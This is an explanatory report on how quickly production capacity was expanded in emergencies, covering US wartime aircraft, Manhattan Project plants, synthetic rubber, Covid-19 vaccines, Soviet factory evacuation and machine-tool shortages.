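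Wright preferred to build branch plants under its own control, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs more freely to car companies, which already had experienced managers. The two firms, the largest engine makers, made similar numbers of engines in their own plants during the war, 136,000 and 130,000. But four car companies made another 209,000 Pratt & Whitney engines, while Wright's two licensees made 82,000. The comparison isn't clean, because the firms made different engines for different planes, but it suggests that using existing management teams was faster than creating new ones.

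Aluminium was also scarce. Early plans relied mainly on figures from the Aluminum Company of America, then the country's only producer, which were much too low, and Roosevelt kept raising his aircraft goals. Even when there was enough raw metal, manufacturers sometimes lacked the forgings, extrusions and high-strength sheet that aircraft required. In March 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department official in charge of aircraft, reported that Ford could double its output of large engines if it had the aluminium. The Army tried designs in steel and wood, but the results were disappointing.

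Forecasters then erred in the other direction. By the end of 1943 aluminium supply had improved so much that the government cancelled three new extrusion plants, and in 1944 it cut aluminium production because it feared a glut. The shortage returned in early 1945 because orders rose suddenly and the B-29 needed more aluminium than expected. The Army released 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee.

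Both sides had a case, but management looks like the more persistent problem. Aluminium shortages limited aircraft production only in isolated instances after the summer of 1943, yet that September the Army was still considering taking over Willow Run. Civilian officials also accused manufacturers of ordering metal badly and hoarding it, so poor management caused some of the material shortages.

### More orders than the economy could fill

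Total military orders had grown beyond what the economy could produce. In 1942 Robert Nathan, Simon Kuznets and other economists at the War Production Board, the civilian agency that directed war industry, compared the armed services' plans with the country's likely output and concluded that the plans could not be met. The military insisted that they must be, and the disagreement is known as the "feasibility dispute". Late in the year the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced their programme for 1943.

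Ordering too much can slow production as well as leave orders unfilled. Suppose ten factories each need 20 tons of aluminium to finish a batch of planes, but only 100 tons are available. Five factories that receive 20 tons each finish five batches, but if the aluminium is split evenly among all ten, they may finish none and fill their floors with incomplete aircraft. Building new factories worsens the problem because construction uses steel and machinery that working plants also need.

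Suppliers had used priority ratings to decide which orders to fill first, but officials could give high ratings to more orders than the available metal could cover. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in the second quarter of 1943, the War Production Board instead divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminium among the main programmes. Each programme then shared out its allotment among its contractors. The official history credits the plan with a smoother flow of materials, though better methods of shaping aluminium helped at about the same time.

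The economists were too pessimistic about aircraft. Ilzetzki notes in *Learning by Necessity* (2023) that Nathan and Kuznets had also thought 50,000 planes beyond the country's capacity, but the industry built nearly twice that many in 1944. This is compatible with their doubts about the total programme, because aircraft had a strong claim on scarce materials, and a single favoured programme can succeed even when the total is impossible.

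By the end of 1943 the country had more munitions plant than it could use. Planners had not foreseen how much output per square foot would rise. Between the start of 1940 and the end of 1944, floor space at the main aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew about 13-fold, while the total weight of airframes produced each year grew 45-fold. Few companies operated at full capacity. Ilzetzki calculates that the median airframe plant used at most 52 per cent of the capacity it would have had with a full workforce around the clock, and that this share fell after 1942. Some investments were wasted. A $23 million plant that Higgins Aircraft ran in New Orleans completed only two transport planes before the war ended.

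### Did the pressure make factories more productive?

Output per worker in aircraft plants rose steeply. Consolidated's San Diego plant needed 24,800 hours of labour to build a B-24 bomber in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. It is harder to tell whether large orders caused such gains, because the government tended to give more orders to plants that were already efficient.

Ilzetzki uses monthly records from 61 plants to estimate how demand affected productivity. Military strategy largely determined whether the country needed more bombers, fighters or transports, so a surge in demand for bombers raised orders at efficient and inefficient bomber plants alike. He therefore predicts demand on each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. A 1 per cent increase in demand measured this way raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent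 within a year. The gain was about 60 per cent larger in plants that were already using their equipment most intensively.

These busy plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods as their output accumulated, and they sent more work to outside plants when demand rose. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". His method compares plants, so it cannot show how much the whole industry gained. Aircraft makers were also still moving from handwork to mass production, and a mature industry might have fewer easy improvements to make under pressure.

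Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that mobilisation made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He estimates that total factor productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. For 1941 to 1945 alone, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* gives a fall of 5.1 per cent a year. Field blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production.

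He points out that the cost of every model can fall without productivity rising. In an invented example, a plant cuts the labour needed to build a B-24 from 100 units to 50, then retools for the B-29, which starts at 300 units and falls to 150. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the plant ends up as productive as it was before retooling. If it is worth only two, the equivalent of one B-24 now takes 75 units, and productivity has fallen by a third. There was no market price to show how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, and wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat.

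Ilzetzki and Field can both be right, because Ilzetzki follows individual models on individual production lines, while Field's totals include the losses when factories changed products. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is the more reliable of his estimates, since output in neither year depends much on the value of bombers. Much wartime equipment was useless for peacetime products, which would lower his measure of productivity in 1948 even if factories had become no worse at production. But surplus equipment cannot explain his other finding, that output per hour of labour hardly grew between 1941 and 1948.

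## How fast were new kinds of plant built when money and talent were no limit?

The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed factories for processes that had worked only in laboratories or had not yet worked, whereas American shipyards and aircraft factories made things that engineers already knew how to make. The project had nearly as much money and talent as it could use. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944 and a total of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

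A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so a plant has to separate it by its slightly lower weight. A reactor makes plutonium by exposing ordinary uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then has to extract the plutonium from the radioactive fuel.

### From ground-breaking to first output

Gosling's dates for the four main plants show when each first produced material, which was well before any of them reached its planned rate.

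| Plant | Purpose | Ground broken | First output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Pilot reactor for plutonium | February 1943 | November 1943 | 9 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Separating uranium with magnets | 18 February 1943 | By end of February 1944 | 12 |
| B Reactor, Hanford, Washington | Plutonium in quantity | 27 August 1943 | 2 February 1945, delivered to the bomb laboratory | 17 |
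| K-25, Oak Ridge | Separating uranium as a gas | June 1943 | 12 March 1945 | 21 |

The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June 1943 as the start of construction, almost twenty months before the first delivery of plutonium. Accounts of the reactor often give a shorter time. The Department of Energy (2020) counts eleven months, from October 1943 to 13 September 1944, when operators began loading fuel. Crews broke ground for the reactor building in October, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn*, but work on the cooling-water plant had started in August.

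Much of the work had to happen in order. Crews worked on the reactor's base and shield from February to mid-May 1944, then spent another month laying the graphite and the top shield, and two more months on wiring and pipes. After the reactor had run, the fuel had to sit in storage for several weeks while its radioactivity fell, before the chemical plant could dissolve it and extract the plutonium.

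### Several routes and few pilot plants

In November 1942 nobody knew which process would work. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, and his committee dropped the centrifuge and took magnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and plutonium reactors straight to full scale. Groves held that time was worth more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none. According to the Nuclear Museum, he preferred trying every possible method at once to looking for the most efficient one.

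The logic is easy to see in an invented example. If each of three routes has an even chance of working by a deadline, and their chances are independent, at least one will work with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

A single route would give 0.5, and no amount of money spent on it afterwards could recover the time lost if it failed.

None of the uranium plants could do the whole job alone in time, but together they succeeded. In June 1944 Groves added thermal diffusion, a process the Navy had been developing separately. The Navy's plant had 100 columns. Groves ordered one with 2,142, to run on steam from K-25's power station, and gave the contractor ninety days. The plant began full operation in March 1945, almost nine months after he ordered it, although finished sections had produced some material earlier. Oak Ridge then used thermal and gaseous diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly, and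 finished enriching it in the magnets at Y-12.

Groves also let construction start before the science was proven. On 1 December 1942 he told DuPont, the chemical company, to start designing and building the plutonium plants, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont insisted on a pilot reactor, X-10, but crews broke ground at Hanford more than two months before X-10 started up. X-10 was also not a small version of the full-size reactor, because it was cooled by air instead of water. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's engineers had to draw blueprints fast enough to stay ahead of the builders. DuPont's experienced organisation spared Hanford some of the shortage of managers that slowed the aircraft plants.

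X-10 was still worth building. In the summer of 1944, tests on its plutonium showed that reactor-made plutonium contained too much of the isotope plutonium-240 for the simple bomb design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb laboratory abandoned that design on 17 July and reorganised around a harder one that used explosives to compress the plutonium. Without the pilot reactor, the laboratory would probably not have discovered the problem until Hanford's first plutonium arrived, more than six months later.

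Y-12 had problems because it was built without a pilot plant. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first "racetrack", a loop of 96 vacuum tanks between large magnets, be running by 1 July, although the design of the tanks was still changing. When operators tried it that autumn, tanks leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. It is hard to say whether a pilot plant would have saved time overall, since building and testing one would also have taken months.

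The magnets needed more copper than the army could spare, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury, and manufacturers made it into strips for the coils. Silver conducts electricity at least as well as copper, and the army could return it after the war. There was no similar stock of electronic tubes, generators and regulators, and shortages of these threatened the schedule more seriously.

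### Xenon in the B Reactor

The B Reactor started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944. It ran for about three hours at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction, and then the power began to fall. The reactor had stopped by the evening of the 28th. It started again the next morning, reached the same power level and then lost power again.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium atoms split. It absorbs neutrons very strongly, and once enough had built up in the fuel, too few neutrons remained to keep the reaction going. After the shutdown the xenon decayed, and the reactor could start again. X-10 had run at far too low a power to reveal the problem. Better theory might have predicted it, but nobody had yet measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons.

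The reactor needed more fuel, and therefore more channels through the graphite. DuPont had already added about 500 aluminium fuel tubes to the physicists' original design, for a total of 2,004, although some scientists had complained that it was being too cautious. Operators loaded the extra tubes until the reaction could overcome the xenon, and discharged the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

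Without the spare tubes, DuPont would probably have had to rebuild the core. Installing the graphite, wiring and pipes had taken three months the first time, when nothing was radioactive.

### A plant without its main component

K-25 depended on a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes. Lighter gas molecules move slightly faster, so the gas that passes through the barrier contains a little more uranium-235. The gain is so small that reaching nearly pure uranium-235 takes about 3,000 steps, according to the Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The first stage may have to pump 100,000 times as much gas as comes out of the last, according to a calculation in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation of the Uranium Isotopes by Gaseous Diffusion*.

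Physicists understood this theory well by December 1941. Making the barrier was much harder, because it had to be porous, strong and resistant to a corrosive gas, and the plant needed it in huge quantities. By November 1942 nickel was the leading candidate, but there was serious doubt that a reliable nickel barrier could be ready before the war ended. Columbia University and two companies, Kellex and Union Carbide, ran major programmes on the problem, and the Nuclear Museum credits each with part of the solution.

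Crews began K-25's main building in September 1943, before anyone had made a barrier good enough to put in it. Planners had by then removed the upper stages from the design, so K-25 would only partly enrich the uranium and Y-12 would do the rest. Early in 1944 Groves ordered a crash programme on the barrier, and that year even the British, who had first championed gaseous diffusion, gave up on the method. Workers were doing final leak tests, with barriers installed, in the winter of 1944–45.

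The barrier determined when the plant could start, so a faster building crew would not have saved time. Starting the building before the barrier was ready did save time, but it was a large gamble. K-25 cost $500 million, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, nearly a quarter of what the whole project had spent by the end of the war.

### Synthetic rubber

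Rubber should have been easier, because the main chemistry was known. German chemists had developed Buna-S, a rubber made from butadiene and styrene, before the war. In August 1940 American chemical, oil and rubber companies brought the government preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year.

The government moved slowly. In May 1941 it contracted for only 40,000 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) of yearly capacity, against a need of about 700,000, according to Hucks (1947). Field blames Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, for dragging out the response to a danger many people had foreseen. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber. By mid-1942 the government had raised planned capacity to 805,000 long tons, of which 705,000 was Buna-S, renamed GR-S for "government rubber, styrene".

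The Polymer Science Learning Center gives these figures for GR-S alone.

| Year | Tons of GR-S | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49-fold |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7-fold |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1-fold |

American Affairs puts total American output of synthetic rubber at 230 tons in 1941 and more than a million tons in 1945. The later figure looks too high, since the plants for other types had a planned capacity of only about 100,000 tons. The same article puts the number of new plants at 51 and their combined cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's.

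The delay after the middle of 1942 came largely from a shortage of equipment. In September the Rubber Survey Committee, under the financier Bernard Baruch, reported that the programme urgently needed assured supplies of construction materials to finish on time. Butadiene plants used many of the same valves, compressors and heat exchangers as refineries making aviation fuel, and builders of convoy escorts wanted some of them too. William Jeffers, a railway president whom Roosevelt had put in charge of rubber, quarrelled publicly with the War and Navy departments over who should have them first. Both sides had a good claim, because aircraft needed both fuel and tyres.

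Forecasts of synthetic rubber output for 1943 fell as the quarrel went on. Time's *The Die Is Cast*, which called the earlier failure the worst scandal of the war effort, forecast 275,000 to 325,000 tons. According to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, Jeffers's own forecast, made during 1943, was 254,000 tons, and 30 per cent of the programme was then complete.

Officials also paid for two ways of making butadiene, from petroleum and from grain alcohol. Alcohol was much more expensive, but the alcohol plants were ready sooner. The first, in West Virginia, shipped butadiene five months after Baruch's report, and builders reused its blueprints for two more plants. In 1944 alcohol supplied about 64 per cent of the butadiene.

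Synthetic rubber output therefore came near the planned rate roughly two years after the decision to build on a large scale. That was no faster than the Manhattan plants reached their first output, even though the rubber chemists had far less to discover. The rubber plants had to produce much more, because the country needed hundreds of thousands of tons of rubber, while a bomb needed kilograms of plutonium.

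### COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 and 2021 are the closest recent equivalent. Messenger RNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, so researchers can design one on a computer once they know the virus's genome. Chinese scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and government researchers settled on a design two days later.

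| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date | Days after design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January 2020 | 0 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 196 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 340 |

The two-day figure is a little misleading because, like a shipyard record that starts at keel laying, it leaves out earlier work. Researchers had spent years studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, and had already worked out how to hold the key viral protein in the right shape.

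Companies shortened the testing by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, including animal studies and early human trials, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports. They could not compress the large trial as easily. It had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease to show whether the vaccinated group caught it less often:

days to collect the cases = cases needed ÷ (unvaccinated volunteers × daily infection rate)

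Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 cases and has 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers, one in 6,000 of whom falls ill each day. That is 2.5 cases a day, so reaching 150 takes 60 days. Recruiting twice as many volunteers cuts this to 30 days. But Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and started counting cases two weeks after the second. Enrolling more people doesn't shorten those six weeks.

Manufacturers prepared for production while the trials were still under way. The US government signed production contracts for six vaccine candidates between July and November 2020, before regulators had authorised any of them (GAO, *COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2021). The AstraZeneca and Sanofi candidates never received US authorisation.

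Converting existing plants saved time here too. BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, agreed in September 2020 to buy a working biotechnology plant in Marburg from Novartis and began making messenger RNA there in February 2021.

Supplies were harder to speed up. One vaccine plant waited four to twelve weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week, according to FDAnews' *GAO Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*. By December 2020 the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts, much as wartime officials had done for metals. Pfizer cut its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because its suppliers took longer than expected to expand.

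Moderna reported selling 102 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, 199 million in the second, 208 million in the third and 297 million in the fourth. Its deliveries were still increasing nearly two years after it settled the design.

All three programmes deliberately wasted money to save time. K-25 was so much cheaper to run than Y-12 that it replaced Y-12's magnets, and much of the money the government spent on unsuccessful vaccines bought nothing it could use. In return, planners saved the months they would have needed to choose between options. Most of the remaining time went on making parts that met the specification, waiting for equipment and finding out whether the product worked.

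## How did the Soviet Union move its arms factories and restart them?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and its armies soon threatened most of the country's arms factories. Over the next six months Soviet workers took apart more than 1,500 plants, loaded the machinery onto trains and set much of it up again in the east. American companies that built or converted aircraft plants spent much of their time waiting for machinery. The Soviet plants already had their machines and many of their workers, so they give some idea of how fast a factory can start when its equipment already exists.

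### Orders without a plan

On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, a mining and metalworking region far to the east of Moscow. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol in southern Ukraine. He also set up the Evacuation Council to organise moving industry out of the war zone. *Industry and the Economy* (Mark Harrison, 2009) gives these dates.

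The Soviet Union had no plan for evacuating its factories. Its doctrine was to stop an invader at the border and then counter-attack, and *Barbarossa* (Harrison, 1992) explains that it had become treasonous to suggest that an enemy might get further. According to Michigan State University's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, Stalin feared that evacuation plans would encourage defeatism. Three senior officials, Lazar Kaganovich, Aleksei Kosygin and Nikolai Shvernik, therefore had to improvise the evacuation.

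Much of the Soviet arms industry was in the exposed west and south because it could expand fastest there. New factories in those regions could use existing suppliers and services, according to *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison, 1994). The east's share of the aircraft industry's factories rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent by 1942.

Managers had to move plants early enough to save them, but not so early that the army lost production it needed. The Russian historian Mukhin concludes that organisational errors delayed the mass evacuation of arms plants until October. The delay did help aircraft factories produce about 2,200 planes a month from July to September, more than twice their rate in the first half of the year.

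### How much moved

By the usual count, the Soviet Union moved 1,523 large enterprises. Michigan State University describes them as defence producers moved in 1941 and 1942, but other counts don't fit that description well. Mukhin counts 1,350 large defence enterprises moved in the second half of 1941 alone. Harrison counts more than 1,500 enterprises in a first wave that lasted until the end of 1941, followed by a smaller wave in 1942 as the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. The figure of 1,523 most likely covers the first wave and includes some plants outside the arms industry.

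*Fortress Dark and Stern* (Goldman and Filtzer, 2021) gives a total of more than 2,400 industrial enterprises evacuated by the autumn of 1942, which includes the second wave and perhaps smaller plants. *Putting Up Moscow* (Holmes, 2011) reports that estimates range from 1,500 to 2,500. Holmes found the Evacuation Council's records chaotic. Officials issued orders, cancelled them, changed their minds again and sometimes never carried them out.

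In a count of enterprises, a plant that moved complete also counts the same as one that sent only its most important machines, and *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* notes that both happened. Rail traffic is a better measure. Holmes gives an average of 165,000 wagons of industrial equipment a month in the second half of 1941, or about 990,000 in total, which is close to Harrison's figure of a million. Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation involved at most an eighth of Soviet industrial assets. The rest stayed in place, and the Germans captured a good deal of it.

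A million wagons in six months is about 5,400 a day. The railways had carried roughly 110,000 wagonloads a day before the war, so the volume alone should have been manageable. The greater problem was slow journeys. When the Russian republic's education ministry began moving from Moscow to Kirov in July, the trip took five days instead of the usual twelve hours or so. In October the same journey took one traveller twelve days, and some baggage took at least seventeen. Because about 5,400 wagons set out each day, each extra day of travel tied up another 5,400. Military trains needed the same railways, and many evacuation trains set off for places that were unprepared for them.

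### How soon production resumed

The Kharkov tractor factory left eastern Ukraine in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, according to Harrison. By comparison, the average new American aircraft plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. But a first delivery is weak evidence that a relocated plant has recovered, because the plant may have assembled a few tanks from parts it brought along. Harrison also reports that some factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

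Aircraft Plant No. 1 left Moscow the same month the Kharkov factory moved. It went to Kuibyshev, now Samara, on the Volga, and absorbed another aircraft plant, No. 122, according to *Factories and shipyards*, a numbered list of Soviet arms plants. Plant No. 1 had made fighters in Moscow, but during the war it mainly built the Il-2 ground-attack plane. Il-2s made up 11,929 of the 16,236 aircraft it built between 1941 and 1945, according to Harrison (2000), *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*.

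The return to earlier rates of output is easier to follow for whole industries. The table gives monthly averages from Harrison's 1994 paper, and the first aircraft figure covers January to June.

| Period | Aircraft | Medium and heavy tanks | Light tanks | Guns | Shells and bombs, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 1941 | 993 | 365 | 90 | 2,020 | 5.3 |
| July–September 1941 | 2,200 | 477 | 184 | 4,605 | 9.9 |
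| October–December 1941 | 1,059 | 384 | 348 | 5,644 | 8.7 |
| January–March 1942 | 1,247 | 715 | 845 | 7,990 | 6.3 |
| April–June 1942 | 2,001 | 1,084 | 1,029 | 9,889 | 8.7 |
| July–September 1942 | 2,463 | 1,549 | 818 | 12,781 | 13.7 |
| October–December 1942 | 2,768 | 1,688 | 512 | 12,037 | 14.7 |

Aircraft output fell by more than half in the last quarter of 1941 and did not pass its summer level until the third quarter of 1942. The industry would have recovered by early 1942 if every aircraft plant had regained its old rate within seven weeks of leaving its original site. Production of medium and heavy tanks fell by only a fifth and recovered by the first quarter of 1942. Shell output kept falling until that quarter, when it was more than a third below its summer level. Gun output was still rising, so factories made fewer shells for each new gun.

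The totals in the table include plants that never moved and civilian factories that had switched to arms, so the evacuated plants probably recovered more slowly than the totals did.

Yearly figures do not show the trough. With 1940 set at 100, Harrison (1989), in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, puts munitions output at 159 in 1941, 317 in 1942, 393 in 1943 and 435 in 1944.

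### Why a restart could be quick

In autumn 1941 Stalin sent Vasilii Emelianov, an arms-industry manager, to Chelyabinsk in the Urals to restart tank production with evacuated equipment. The plant could not make some turret parts without a large press. According to Emelianov's memoir, which Harrison quotes, setting one up took four to six months in peacetime. A colleague suggested bringing in camp beds and food so the crew could work without the usual breaks, and the managers agreed on a target of 17 days. The press was working within two weeks.

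Emelianov was hardly a neutral witness, but his story is believable because the press already existed and workers had already poured its foundations. Working day and night gives three times as many hours as a single eight-hour shift, so two weeks equalled about six weeks of ordinary work. The rest of the time saved must have come from larger crews, skipped procedures or slack in the peacetime estimate. Workers could not have built a new press in two weeks, even working day and night, and heavy machinery was scarce everywhere.

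Evacuated plants could also use the steelworks, tractor plants and other heavy industry that the Soviet Union had built in the Urals and western Siberia during the 1930s. Some moved into existing works or unfinished buildings, and others merged with a local factory, as Plant No. 1 did. Harrison describes the arrival of the evacuated factories as these regions' second industrial revolution in ten years.

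The quickest restarts probably owed more to existing buildings and services than the popular image of machines running in open fields within weeks suggests. That image has some basis, since Goldman and Filtzer describe workers reassembling their factories in the open. But a plant in a field still needed electricity, a rail link and housing for its workers, and much of the east was short of all three.

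Crews also brought experience of mass production, because in the mid-1930s the government had forced most arms factories to adopt it, using standard, interchangeable parts. In his 2000 paper, Harrison considers this change the main reason Soviet industry outproduced Germany's despite having a weaker base. At the beginning of 1944, Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and the Soviet Union 18. A plant that kept making a standard design could use its existing drawings and tools at the new site. Harrison's argument is somewhat indirect, because it relies on ruling out other explanations, such as larger resources or better mobilisation plans. But Soviet war production clearly built up faster, coming within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, about 18 months before German production neared its own.

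Workers were harder to replace than buildings. Many skilled people had died in the fighting or were behind German lines. In early 1942 the aircraft industry had 215,000 unfilled jobs, a very large shortage for an industry that employed only 817,000 people in September 1943. The government filled about a third of the new jobs in the arms industries in 1942 by conscripting civilians who had not been working, and another 8 per cent with prisoners and exiles. A decree of December 1941 put arms workers under military discipline, and tribunals tried some 200,000 people a year for leaving their jobs. Evacuated aircraft workers lived in extremely hard conditions that began to improve only by 1944, according to Mukhin's *Aircraft Builders in Evacuation* (2010).

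### What it cost the rest of the economy

Harrison argues that the rush to save and expand the arms industry nearly wrecked everything it depended on. Between the first and second halves of 1941, supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third, iron and steel by up to half, and machine tools by two fifths. German conquests caused much of these losses, but the evacuation made them worse. It used transport and building labour that civilian industry needed and sent factories to places that could not support them. The Kirov region alone took in 115 enterprises and about 250,000 people, equal to a tenth of its earlier population.

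The arms industry then took a much larger share of the country's reduced supplies. Between 1940 and 1942 its share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 per cent, and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent. It still ran short of parts and materials. By the end of 1941 the country had almost stopped producing ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metal. Aircraft-engine plants met only 24 per cent of their plan in December, so a reassembled airframe plant might well have had no engines to install.

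By 1942 the economy had shrunk by at least two fifths, and more than 60 per cent of what remained went to the war. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day that year, with the worst losses in labour camps and besieged Leningrad. He judges that the country could not have kept up the effort for more than a few months longer without some relief.

Part of that relief came from the Allies, who supplied about 5 per cent of Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. Arms output had recovered before the larger deliveries arrived, so aid cannot explain most of the restart. Aid did more to keep the economy going afterwards, because it included metals, fuel and food, which the arms drive had made scarce. Harrison credits both aid and the Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk with helping to stabilise the economy.

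The evacuation could probably have been more efficient. Mukhin identifies at least one avoidable delay, and a few prepared sites with housing and power would surely have reduced the time that plants stood idle. Harrison doubts that the question of efficiency makes sense, but that seems too strong. Neither historian doubts that the evacuation was worthwhile, and Mukhin thinks the Soviet Union could not have won the war without it.

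### Moving machines and making new ones

Soviet munitions output doubled between 1941 and 1942, even though moving a factory adds no machines and can lose capacity on the way. Harrison also finds that investment in 1942 was too low to replace the plant and equipment that wore out.

The increase in munitions output came mainly from switching existing resources to arms and using them more intensively. Employment in specialised arms work rose by half, from 1.6 million in 1940 to 2.4 million in 1942, while munitions output more than tripled, so output per worker roughly doubled. In engineering and metalworking as a whole, output per worker rose about 2.5-fold, according to Harrison's 2000 paper. Longer hours multiplied it by about 1.36, and higher output per hour multiplied it by 1.82.

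Most of these gains were hard to repeat. Workers could not keep lengthening their day, and the arms industry already had three quarters of the fuel and power. Munitions output grew by only another 37 per cent between 1942 and 1944, although by then the government was also letting civilian industry recover.

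## Why did machine tools, large forgings and other heavy equipment set the pace?

The Martin aircraft plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half of them by then, according to *The Production Record*. Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut or shape metal parts. Every arms factory needed them, and so did the factories that made machine tools.

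### A small trade that equips itself

In early 1940 the American machine tool industry had about 350 plants, Time reported. In a good year it sold some $200 million worth of tools, about as much as the car industry sold in a month. Craftsmen who had served long apprenticeships built the machines largely by hand. Most of the plants were already working around the clock, so they had little room to add shifts, and several told customers to expect a wait of a year or more.

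Toolmakers could hire new workers, but experienced workers had to train them. Warner & Swasey, a lathe maker in Cleveland, took on nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, after the Korean War began. It had only 600 production workers to train them, and its efficiency fell in the ratio of 90 to 57, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). If that ratio measures output per worker, and all the recruits went into production, the company's production workforce grew by about 167 per cent and its output by about 69 per cent.

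Heavy machines also need heavy castings, and thick metal cools slowly. Foundry engineers estimate how long a casting takes to solidify with a simple rule:

solidification time = C × (volume ÷ surface area)²

where C depends on the metal and the mould. A one-metre cube has four times the ratio of volume to surface of a 25-centimetre cube, so it takes sixteen times as long. Makers then usually reheat a large casting gently and cool it again, because trapped stresses would later bend the finished machine. A foundry with more moulds can make more castings a month, but it can do little to hurry any one of them.

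These steps take days or weeks, but customers were waiting a year, mostly for earlier orders to be filled. By Little's law, the wait in this queue, in months, equals the unfilled orders divided by monthly output, so raising output shortens it. But a toolmaker needs machine tools to raise its output. Time's *Production the Key to Rearmament*, written during the Korean War, gives this as one reason the industry was so far behind.

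Suppose a toolmaker has 100 machines, and each produces a tenth of a new machine a month. If the company sells everything, it delivers 10 a month. If it keeps everything, it has 200 machines after a little over seven months, but its customers get nothing in that time. It can then deliver 20 a month, and about fifteen months after the start it has delivered as many in total as if it had never expanded. This assumes that workers, floor space and parts grow in step with the machines, which they rarely did. One New England toolmaker complained that machines complete except for an electric starter were taking up floor space he needed for the next ones.

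### The shortage of 1940 to 1942

The machine-tool output figures come from Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* and *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and from the Senate report. The index of total American metalworking output comes from Ristuccia and Tooze's *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (2013).

| Year | Machine-tool output, $ million | Metalworking output, 1929 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
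| 1939 | 200 | 83 |
| 1940 | 450 | 115 |
| 1941 | 775 to 840 | 183 |
| 1942 | 1,540 | 264 |
| 1943 | below 1942 | 374 |
| 1944 | below 1942 | 382 |

Machine-tool output roughly doubled every year for three years, though higher prices account for some of the rise. The industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941. Output peaked in 1942, a year or two before output peaked at the factories that used the tools. Early in 1942 the War Production Board asked for $166 million worth of tools a month, or about $2 billion a year, but the industry delivered only a little over three quarters of that.

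*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) gives typical delivery times for machine tools as six to twelve months. Companies often made the delay worse by ordering tools only after they had settled the main weapon contract, when they already needed the tools to start production. Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine *American Machinist*, worked out the government's priorities for machine tools. He found that officials were convinced the country needed new plants but were mostly unaware that the buildings would be worthless without tools.

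Some of the tools did not yet exist, and Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. The heaviest tools were slow to build even when the design was familiar. The War Production Board's *Production Goes to War* reports that the press used to form a tank's turret took longer to build than the tank, and the boring mill used to cut the turret ring took longer still.

The government had more control over who received machine tools than over the total supply. In October 1940 the Army's air arm asked for a ban on exporting any tool that could help make aircraft. Officials refused a complete ban because Britain, and later the Soviet Union, needed tools urgently. In 1942 alone the United States supplied Britain with 47,000 tools. After Pearl Harbor the government set up a pool of the most common types, which it leased or sold to manufacturers. *The Production Record* describes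 the pool as very helpful, although Wanek reports that some companies hoarded tools that other plants needed.

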